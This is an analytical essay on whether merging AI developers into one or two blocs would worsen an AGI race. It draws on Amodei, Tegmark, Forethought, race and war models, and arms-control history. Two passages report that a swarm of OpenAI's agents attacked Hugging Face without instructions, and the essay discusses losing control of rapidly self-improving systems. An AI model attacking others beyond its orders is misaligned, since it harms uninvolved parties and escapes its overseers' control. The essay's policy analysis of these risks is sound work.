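In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a strategy he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing. The coalition would be a tight bloc with a lead,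 but it could still contain many developers.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same year in *The Hopium Wars* that an entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an arms race, both sides would lose if either built AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He wanted each country to adopt safety standards that allowed AI tools people can control and kept AGI off the market until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees. He thought the United States and China would do this out of self-interest, as they already do with medicines and aircraft, and could later press other countries to follow.

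Amodei and Tegmark agreed that people could lose control of AGI, but Amodei was much more confident that developers would learn how to prevent this in time. If they need one more year of research, a lead of about a year is extremely valuable. If they need a couple of decades, which Tegmark thought would be worth the wait, no merger could produce a long enough lead, and both sides would have to hold back. Amodei also thought it mattered greatly whether democracies or authoritarian governments built AGI first, while Tegmark thought this hardly mattered because nobody would control the AGI.

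Tegmark also doubted that companies would keep an important safety discovery to themselves. A company that had a real plan for controlling AGI would want its competitors to use it, in case one of them won. If he is right, developers do not need to merge to share their most important safety findings, although a finding that also made systems more capable would still be hard to give away.

### A single Western project

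The companies in Amodei's coalition could have stayed separate. In a December 2024 note, Forethought considered merging all Western AGI development into one project. Its best guess was that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but it was so uncertain that it warned readers against confidence in either direction. It expected China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the project's models. It also thought that if the merger was partly meant to beat China, the American government would find it politically harder to stop development at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

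Forethought's main objection to a single project was that it would concentrate power. The project would be closely tied to the American government, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. A small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself or build secret loyalties into them, which would increase the risk of a coup. The rest of the world would also have less access to advanced AI, because no rival would be competing to sell it. Forethought considered remedies such as letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, but doubted that a very powerful project would respect them.

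This judgement depended on the alternative, competition between Western companies, being tolerable. Forethought considered it feasible to regulate the worst effects of that competition, and listed a failure to do so among the ways it might be wrong.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead considers a collaboration between governments, mostly in unfinished work that Forethought does not plan to continue. The effect of such a project on the race would depend largely on which governments took part. Including China would remove the rival that makes a lead seem necessary, while a project of American allies would be closer to Amodei's entente.

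### Slowing down without merging

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) took up the phrase in September. Amodei had previously wanted democracies to scale quickly, but he now wanted companies to slow down. He wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to.

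Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Merging would give four equal developers at most ten extra months for safety work, slightly less than a year.

Amodei's plan would leave the companies separate. Each would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could tell each company whether the others were keeping an agreement. Amodei admitted that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government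 support. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so companies that want to slow down together may need permission.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment. Altman's pledge is a good example of the competition over safety that Forethought had hoped for.

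Keeping the pledge has been harder. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A merger would remove that problem between its members, since they would no longer have secrets to keep from each other.

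Companies have also stopped some of their work without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. Anthropic announced in August that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

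These pauses are evidence against the simplest race models, in which a competitor never slows down while a close rival keeps going. But they were short or open-ended responses to problems with the companies' own systems, so they do not show that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to his own first step. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. The regulation that Forethought's case for separate companies relied on was therefore still missing. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that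 would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

### Would a leader spend its lead?

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks it has sometimes made sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes failed to. Amodei says that a leading company has more influence on its competitors' safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

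Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown that applied to every company would help preserve Anthropic's position. Amodei is open about this advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. His proposal differs from the argument that a leader will use its lead to be more cautious, because he wants everyone on his side to slow down together while China stays behind.

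For that reason, Amodei pairs the slowdown with restrictions on China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures against distillation. He thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei assumes and leaves more room for caution. Alberto similarly argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

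President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He rejected the slowdown, insisting that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. If his view is typical of governments, they would defend a longer lead rather than use it to slow down. That view would matter even more after a merger, because a national project would probably need the president's consent to pause training, whereas OpenAI's managers could pause their own in 2026 without asking the White House.

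### China as a reason to keep going

Like Trump, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has cited foreign competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him writing in August of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for Amodei, who fears both moving too fast and giving China an opening.

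China sees little need to slow down, partly because it is already behind and short of advanced chips, according to Prensa Libre's *Xi Jinping y Donald Trump buscan una IA segura*, published just before Xi and Trump met in September. Selina Xu, who researches Chinese AI policy for the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, has heard Chinese policymakers say that the Americans are already slowing them down. The state-run Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

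Export controls are meant to make an American slowdown safe, but they are also one reason China distrusts it. Prensa Libre reports that Beijing sees Amodei's support for the controls as proof that appeals to safety can be a pretext for containment. A bloc that insists on keeping its lead while it slows down is asking the other bloc to accept staying behind permanently.

A country can refuse to slow down without racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on such a race. If that is right, an American merger with the declared aim of reaching AGI first could prompt China to start racing.

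### Competition among Chinese developers

China's companies compete hard with each other. Two days before Xi arrived in the United States, Alibaba announced new AI chips, plans for 20 gigawatts of data centres, and a model in development with up to ten trillion parameters. Around the same time, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Xiaomi showed how their AI systems could improve themselves, and Huawei brought forward new chips intended to replace Nvidia's. Abroad, Z.ai has helped Malaysia build its own AI infrastructure, while MiniMax won a contract to build a national platform for the Saudi company Humain.

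These companies also share more than their American competitors do. Several release their models' weights, so a Chinese developer can build on a rival's work without merging with it. Prensa Libre describes this as a way to get more out of limited computing power. Open weights provide some of the benefits of a merger, but they do not let two companies use each other's chips or discourage either from rushing out its next model.

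This rivalry's effect on safety testing is harder to see from outside. Chinese regulators have introduced rules for chatbots, and security officials have warned about misuse of AI tools. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Prensa Libre that existential risk is not a major topic in Chinese policymaking, so companies may face little official pressure to slow down over the risk of losing control of AI.

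China might gain more from merging its developers than the United States would, because its advanced chips are scarce and split among several developers. Suppose the American side is four months ahead and merges four equal developers, while China merges six. The Americans would gain about ten months and the Chinese about thirteen, cutting the American lead to one month. The real figures would differ, since Alibaba probably has far more computing power than a start-up like Moonshot AI. An American government that merged its companies to extend its lead would be relying on Beijing not to do the same.

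## Does a two-sided race make a rush or a first strike more tempting?

Beijing could respond to an American merger by merging its own companies or, more dangerously, by attacking the American project before it succeeded or releasing a Chinese system before anyone knew whether it was safe. Some theorists think a race with only two sides makes both an attack and a rushed release more tempting, because each side knows exactly who will gain if it loses.

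### When one side's gain is the other's loss

Relative gains are what a party gains compared with its rivals. Between two parties, one's relative gain is always the other's relative loss. Suppose a joint research programme would be worth 3 units to the United States and 2 to China. If China cared only about its position relative to the United States, it would refuse, because it would fall behind by 1 unit. If there were also a third power that gained nothing from the programme, China would still fall 1 unit behind the United States but would move 2 ahead of the third power. It might then accept, even if it cared only about relative gains.

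A race isn't zero-sum just because it has two sides, though having only two makes it easier to think of it that way. Governments rarely care only about their relative position. If Beijing gave equal weight to its own gain (2) and its position relative to Washington (−1), the total would be positive (1), so it would accept the programme even with no third power involved. An AI catastrophe could also leave both countries worse off.

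Some people go further and claim that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will dominate the world permanently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who believe this might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

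Neither government has consistently acted on this belief. The paper notes that Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. It also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to superintelligence.

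### Copeland's declining powers

In 1996 the political scientist Dale Copeland challenged the view, which Waltz had made popular, that two great powers are less likely than several to fight a major war. In Copeland's theory, a great power starts a major war mainly because it fears decline. A rising power can wait, since it will be stronger later. A power past its peak may decide that if it has to fight at all, it should fight now, in what theorists call a preventive attack.

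The number of great powers affects how strong a declining power must be before it risks an attack. When there are only two, no third great power can join the declining power's rival or take advantage of a costly victory, so Copeland expects that the declining power may attack even when it is merely equal to its rival. When there are several, a war against one equal could ruin it, because the others might join in or let the two exhaust each other and then overtake both. It is therefore likely to attack only if it is clearly stronger than each of the others.

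A simple example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a declining power thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving if it waits. If it attacks, it has to win the war and then survive the powers that stayed out, each of which has an independent one-in-four chance of ruining it.

| Other great powers looking on | Chance of surviving a war it is 50% likely to win | Chance of victory it needs before attacking beats waiting |
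|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 38% | 53% |
| 2 | 28% | 71% |
| 3 | 21% | 95% |

A declining power does better by attacking if it has an even chance of winning and there are no bystanders, but with three bystanders it would have to be almost certain of victory.

Copeland's historical cases broadly fit this pattern. Germany had the strongest army in Europe in 1914 but feared Russia's growth. In his two-power cases, Sparta went to war with Athens, and Carthage with Rome, as rough equals. Another two-power case is the rivalry between France and the Habsburgs from 1521, although Hopf found that wars were no more frequent then than in the multipolar decades before. Copeland could still be right about how strong a power has to be before it attacks, since Hopf measured only how often wars happened. But a handful of cases, most of them centuries old, can't firmly establish the theory.

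Copeland developed the theory in his book *The Origins of Major War* (2000). According to Adam R Brown's *Copeland*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, a declining state can reassure its rival, do nothing, try to deter it, start a crisis or start a war. It chooses the option that gives it the best chance of survival. The choice depends partly on its present military strength and on how steep and how certain its decline will be if it does nothing. The state also weighs whether a hard line would stop the decline or start a war by accident, and how likely the rival is to attack later if left to grow.

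Copeland expects states in military decline to take greater risks when they are also behind in economic power and in the resources to build it. Such states have less reason to think that time will help, because they can't count on reversing the decline by spending more, as a state with a stronger economy than its rival often can.

### A bloc that expects to fall behind in AI

China's position in AI could support either conclusion. It has a larger industrial base than the United States but far fewer advanced chips. If its leaders expect to make enough chips before AI transforms military power, Copeland's theory gives them a reason to wait. If they expect American AI to start improving itself so quickly that China can never catch up, the chip shortage looks like the start of a deep and permanent decline.

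American export controls make the second expectation more plausible. They reduce what China can do with AI today, but in Copeland's theory they also make a risky response more attractive. American leaders could have a similar fear if they thought their lead in chips was temporary and China's industrial strength would eventually decide the race.

A declining power would also consider who would profit from a war. No third country's AI is close enough to the frontier to take the lead easily if the United States and China destroyed each other's data centres. But Russia, India and the European Union might all gain in ordinary military and economic power, so Copeland's reason for caution still applies. Its strength depends on how strong the bystanders are, so one well-armed non-aligned country would give more reason for caution than thirty small ones.

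Nuclear weapons make a full-scale attack, Copeland's more extreme option, much less attractive than it was for Sparta, because it would probably reduce the attacker's own chance of survival. A limited strike or a cyberattack would be more tempting. Bystanders also do less to discourage these smaller attacks, because a state that disables a data centre with malicious code doesn't exhaust itself and leaves other powers little weakness to exploit.

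*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that either government would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and nobody knows whether a cyberattack could stop a large AI project. It is also hard to imagine a government risking war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it had clear evidence that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

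### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the case for racing for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from it. They identify two assumptions behind it. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include the ability to overcome another country's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first.

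If China's leaders meet that description, they will see an American project as a threat to China's existence. They may then decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories is less dangerous than letting the project succeed. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and doubt all of them. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would be hard to conceal. Or China might think it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself, but then the two countries would be so close that neither had time to spare for safety.

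Changing the gap between the two countries might replace the danger of a rush with the danger of a first strike, or the reverse. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, competitors have a reason to take fewer precautions when the gap is narrow. Katzke and Futerman argue that a wide gap gives the country that is behind a reason to attack.

The American project's lead will not last if Chinese spies can copy its work, but if they can't, China has a stronger reason to use force. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to destroy.

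The same assumptions make losing control of the system more likely and more harmful. An AI system that could defeat the world's strongest armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. To gain such an advantage before anyone else caught up, the system would probably have to improve extremely quickly. Methods that controlled its weaker predecessors might then stop working before researchers could replace them.

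Even a system that obeyed its operators could threaten American democracy. Katzke and Futerman, like Forethought, fear a coup, because the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other countries.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race between them is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, while the one that held back gets nothing. (The text makes this order clear, although their table appears to print the last two figures the other way round.)

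With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other state will too. But suppose there are four other states, and any one of them can spoil the result for everyone by racing. If the four decide independently, the state needs to think each has about a 58 per cent chance of holding back. More states therefore make it harder to avoid a rush in this kind of race.

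The payoffs matter at least as much as the number of states. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state facing one other would need to be 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back, and a state facing four others would need to be 84 per cent confident in each of them. A government that thinks it can easily control superintelligence might value restraint even less and race however much it trusted the others.

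### Why the fear of a shared disaster may not stop a rush

In a race that has already begun, even an enormous shared disaster may not discourage either side from going first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. Their payoffs are:

state that deploys first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

state that comes second = SπV − (1 − π)D

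V is the value of AGI that works safely, and π is the probability that it does. D is the harm a catastrophe does to each state, I is the cost of deployment, and S is the loser's share of the prize. The payoffs for going first and coming second both include (1 − π)D, because a catastrophe harms both states whichever of them caused it. The term therefore cancels out when a state compares the two.

Suppose V is 2, π is 80 per cent, D is 10, I is 1 and the loser gets nothing. Going first is then worth −1.4, and coming second is worth −2. A state that expects its rival to deploy will therefore go first, even though it expects a net loss. With the other values unchanged, going first beats coming second once V exceeds 1.25, but deployment is not worthwhile in itself until V exceeds 3.75. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

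If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the lower limit stays at 1.25, but the upper limit rises to 26.25. Deployment is then a bad idea over a much wider range, but neither state is more willing to let its rival go first.

In Tan's model, a state that waits still suffers a catastrophe if its rival deploys an unsafe AI system. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, waiting usually keeps a state safe. During the Cold War, neither superpower would suffer a nuclear catastrophe as long as neither attacked.

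The comparison leaves out the case where neither state deploys. That case is worth 0 to both in the example, which is better than −1.4 or −2. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to speed up, so his states resemble Katzke and Futerman's after trust has broken down. The models differ more on whether a state can count on its rival to hold back than on what it should do if the rival races.

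Mistrust becomes more dangerous if each side thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a state gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. With D at 10, that difference is worth one unit, which cancels the cost of deployment. The state would then prefer to go first if a safe AGI had any value to it. A worse catastrophe strengthens this motive, so a government worried about safety may have more reason to rush. Two blocs that know little about each other's safety work could easily each believe their own was better.

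Tan expects the same cancellation with more than two players but leaves a full treatment to later research. A small extension of his formulas suggests that more players could make matters worse if the winner promises to share its prize. In the example with two states, promising 40 per cent to the loser eliminates the suicide region. With five states, the same 40 per cent is split among four losers, who get only 10 per cent each, and the suicide region returns for V between 2.5 and 6.25.

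### Would a faster race be safer?

Racing might still be safer than a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and the think tank RAND commissioned their papers.

Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. They may assume the worst and attack rather than wait to face a stronger opponent. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty about each other's strength and intentions led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period.

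She also thinks AGI could help governments understand each other. A government considering a blockade could use it to forecast how other countries might respond. If rivals used similar methods and saw similar forecasts, they might be less likely to misread each other's actions.

Her argument depends on governments being able to track each other's progress, for instance through published test results and the amount of computing power developers use. She admits that a state that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the uncertain period could last for decades unless development sped up.

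But seeing a rival more clearly can also lead a state to attack or rush. In Copeland's theory, a state attacks because it can see that it is declining. Tan expects reliable monitoring to reduce the pressure while neither side is close to AGI, but to cause a sprint near the end, when the slower side learns that it is about to lose. Kreps is more convincing about wars that start from a misunderstanding than about wars that start because a government understands its position accurately.

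Miles Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. He notes that companies sometimes held models back for months in the past, while outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Shortening the uncertain period would give them even less time to test their models.

Kreps's argument somewhat supports having fewer competitors, since two national programmes would be easier to follow than the plans of a dozen companies. But with only two, the side that was losing would also find out sooner.

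### More attackers and harder questions about who did it

If several powers have AI worth fighting over, an attack could happen between any two of them. Suppose two rivals have a 10 per cent chance of attacking each other over some period. Five powers form ten pairs, so they would be equally safe only if the risk for each pair were about 1 per cent. Copeland's bystanders may make each attack less likely, but they would have to reduce the risk for each pair roughly tenfold.

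A two-sided AI race can have more than two possible attackers. Katzke and Futerman point out that American superintelligence would threaten Russia's nuclear deterrent as well as China's. So Russia would have a reason to sabotage the American project even if it had no chance of building superintelligence itself.

A saboteur is harder to identify when more states have a motive. Suppose investigators find evidence that fits one suspect nine times better than any other. If the suspects are one rival government and one criminal group, equally likely at the start, the investigators can be 90 per cent sure who did it. If there are four rival governments and a criminal group, again equally likely, they can be only 69 per cent sure. A government might retaliate at 90 per cent but hesitate at 69, so a saboteur would have less to fear when there are more rivals.

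Since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, investigators may also have to consider whether an AI system acted without orders, even if only two governments are competing. A government with one main enemy may blame that enemy too quickly, and a third party could exploit this to start a conflict between the two.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its facilities, threaten retaliation, or give its rivals reasons to prefer peace, such as a share in the technology. Covert sabotage mainly undermines the threat of retaliation. A state with many possible attackers would have to rely more on strong defences and on good relations with each of them.

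In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose preventing a rush through the threat of sabotage. They expect states to deter each other from attempting to dominate through AI by threatening to disable any project that tries, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. A dangerous project is more likely to be stopped when more rivals are watching. If each rival independently has a 70 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it, the chance that at least one of four will do so is 99 per cent.

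The risk of a mistaken attack also rises with the number of rivals. If each rival has a 10 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project because it looks dangerous, the chance of a needless attack rises from 10 per cent with one rival to 34 per cent with four. This assumes that the rivals judge independently. If three of them belonged to the same bloc, shared their intelligence and agreed on a response, they would act more like a single rival, stopping fewer dangerous projects but also attacking fewer harmless ones.

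### Which dangers need a decisive advantage?

James Fearon doubts that AI will ever let a state attack a nuclear power safely. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, without being able to rehearse under real conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements, or systems disconnected from outside networks. If he is right, winning an AI race would bring much less benefit than the people who want to race believe.

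Katzke and Futerman's "The Manhattan Trap" argues only that a decisive advantage would make racing too dangerous. The argument would lose most of its force if AI spread gradually and other countries could keep up, because China would have much less reason to attack and the United States much less reason to race. A country could still seek a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence.

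Tan's suicide region also depends on the winner taking nearly all the benefits. If the loser keeps a large enough share, a state can accept its rival going first, and the risk of catastrophe again influences its decision.

Copeland's argument rests on a weaker assumption. A declining power only has to believe that its own position will become much worse and is unlikely to recover, not that its rival will rule the world. A large and lasting economic or military gap could be enough. Of these arguments, his also depends most directly on there being two great powers, because a state no stronger than its rival can attack only when there are no strong bystanders.

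Even if no AI could provide a decisive advantage, the belief that one could might cause a war, because governments act on what they believe. Mueller stresses this gap between perception and reality. A state that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike as readily as one that was right. Fearon's technical argument can prevent such an attack only if officials in both governments accept it.

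Other dangers don't depend on a belief in superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI because it feared a surprise attack. Hidden cyberattacks could leave a government confident in forces that its enemy had already disabled, and both sides would then enter a war expecting to win. An AI race would add to existing tensions over Taiwan and its chip factories. A crisis there could lead to war between the United States and China long before either had anything resembling superintelligence.

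## Do two blocs reach agreements more easily than many parties?

Rival governments could make a rush or a first strike less likely by agreeing on limits and keeping to them. This seems easier for two parties than for ten, because there are fewer governments to satisfy and watch. But two rivals are more likely to judge every proposal by which side gains more.

### Finding a deal and punishing cheats

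The political scientist Kenneth Oye argued in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that as the number of states grows, it becomes harder to find a deal that suits them all, to recognise cheating and to punish it.

Suppose each government has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a given draft, independently of the others. Two governments will both accept it 64 per cent of the time, five will all accept it 33 per cent of the time, and ten will all accept it 11 per cent of the time. Negotiators can revise the draft, but a change that persuades one government may lead another to reject it.

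Cheating is also easier to trace with only two parties. If somebody secretly breaks the agreement, the honest party knows who it was. With five parties, each has four others to watch, which makes 20 separate monitoring tasks unless they all trust one inspectorate to do it.

Punishing cheaters may be the hardest part of an agreement among many parties. When there are only two parties and one cheats, the other can resume whatever the agreement banned, and this harms only the cheater. But if one of five cheats, a government that retaliates this way also threatens the three that kept their word, so each honest party may hope that another will act. This would be a serious problem for a limit on frontier AI, because a country that resumed training in response to Chinese cheating could use the resulting system against anyone.

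In the 1980s the United States could use a more precise punishment. In 1983 its satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty limiting missile defences did not allow one. Washington stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude a new agreement on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the station. The threat worked partly because Moscow wanted the new agreement and no third country could offer a substitute.

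### A deal worth three to one side and five to the other

Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that if states care about relative gains, this concern hinders cooperation most when there are only two of them, and its effect shrinks quickly as others join.

Suppose a deal would give country A 3 units and country B 5, and A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the other countries. If A and B are the only countries, A will refuse because it would fall 2 behind. If there are also three countries that gain nothing, the four countries other than A gain an average of 1.25, so A comes out 1.75 ahead and accepts.

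Refusing a deal also becomes riskier when there are more countries. If A turns B down, B may make the same deal with C, and A would then fall behind both.

Snidal was arguing against realists such as Joseph Grieco, who thought concern about relative gains often prevented cooperation. In a 1993 exchange with Snidal and Robert Powell in the *American Political Science Review*, Grieco objected that Snidal's analysis did not properly capture the uneven gains that realists worried about most. Snidal defended his conclusion.

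The example above has uneven gains, and extra countries still help. But it assumes that A worries equally about everyone. Let r be the weight A gives to its relative position, and w the share of that worry it directs at B. Since the others gain nothing, the deal is worth this much to A:

(1 − r) × 3 + r × (3 − 5w) = 3 − 5rw

A accepts if rw is below 0.6, where r is the weight it gives its relative position and w is the share of its worry directed at B. With two countries, w is 1, so A refuses if r is above 0.6. With five countries and equal worry about each of the other four, w is 0.25 and A always accepts. But if A directs four-fifths of its worry at B, it refuses if r is above 0.75, so agreement is not much easier than with two countries.

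Adding India or France to the AI race would therefore do little to help Washington and Beijing agree if each still worried mainly about the other. For the same reason, Snidal's argument is a stronger case for easing their rivalry than for adding frontier AI programmes.

Powell had taken a different approach in a 1991 model. His states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more from a deal may later use its advantage to attack. States refuse unequal deals when the damage they expect from war is low enough to make it a realistic option, and accept them when it is too high. Their concern about relative gains therefore depends on what a rival could do with its gains.

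By this reasoning, some AI agreements should be much easier to reach than others. A promise to report accidents gives neither side a weapon, while a sale of advanced chips might. Sharing a method for controlling powerful AI falls in between, because it would make a rival's systems safer but might let the rival deploy them sooner.

### Five navies and two superpowers

Arms control offers a few cases for comparing these arguments. In November 1921 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy met in Washington to discuss their navies, and signed a treaty less than three months later. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The governments scrapped ships, including some still under construction, and largely stopped building new battleships for ten years.

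Five parties had quickly agreed to limit the most powerful weapon of their time. They were unusually willing because the First World War had left them short of money. American codebreakers had also read Japan's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew how small a share Japan would accept. In return, Japan got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

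The treaty didn't cap the total tonnage of cruisers, so the navies competed to build more of them. A conference in 1927 failed to solve the problem. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on cruiser limits, but France and Italy did not accept them. Japan increasingly resented its smaller share, and in 1934 it announced that it would leave the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. The number of parties made the treaty harder to fix, but it failed because Japan would no longer accept a smaller share.

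The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. They were much slower to limit their main weapons, and did not limit the number of strategic missiles until 1972. By then, the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles, up from a few dozen at the time of the crisis.

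The Soviet Union had little reason to accept a freeze while it was far behind. After it caught up, the two countries signed the SALT agreement of 1972, which allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 missile launchers and the United States 1,710. The United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile. Congress then passed a resolution demanding that future treaties give the United States equal numbers. Snidal expected this kind of objection when there are only two parties, but here it did not prevent the agreement.

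| Agreement | Parties | What it did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | Limited battleships and aircraft carriers | Japan gave notice in 1934; lapsed in 1936 |
| Hotline agreement, 1963 | 2 | Linked Washington and Moscow by teletype | The two sides later upgraded the equipment |
| SALT interim agreement, 1972 | 2 | Froze the number of missile launchers | Lapsed in 1977 |
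| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 2 | Limited defences against missiles | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States withdrew in 2019 |

Two of the superpower treaties lasted about thirty years, more than twice as long as the naval treaty. Two rivals can also accept very unequal terms. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. By then, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and relief from the cost of the arms race. The treaty also depended on an American ally, West Germany, which had its own Pershing missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had to promise to scrap them before the superpowers could finish the deal.

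These cases don't show that two parties agree sooner than several. The five naval powers limited their battleships without first going through a crisis like the one over Cuba, though they had just fought a world war. The superpowers' agreements lasted longer, but both superpowers also had nuclear weapons and could survive a good deal of cheating, so it is hard to know how much it helped that there were only two of them.

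### Why a third nuclear power is hard to add

A treaty between two powers becomes less useful to both if a third catches up. When the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, it blamed Russian cheating, but American officials also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and President Trump wants China to join its replacement. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) cites a Pentagon projection that China will have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

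Cutting every arsenal by the same percentage would keep China in third place, much as the Washington treaty kept Japan there. A common ceiling near the present American level would allow China to build thousands more warheads and leave the United States facing two rivals that together had twice as many as it did.

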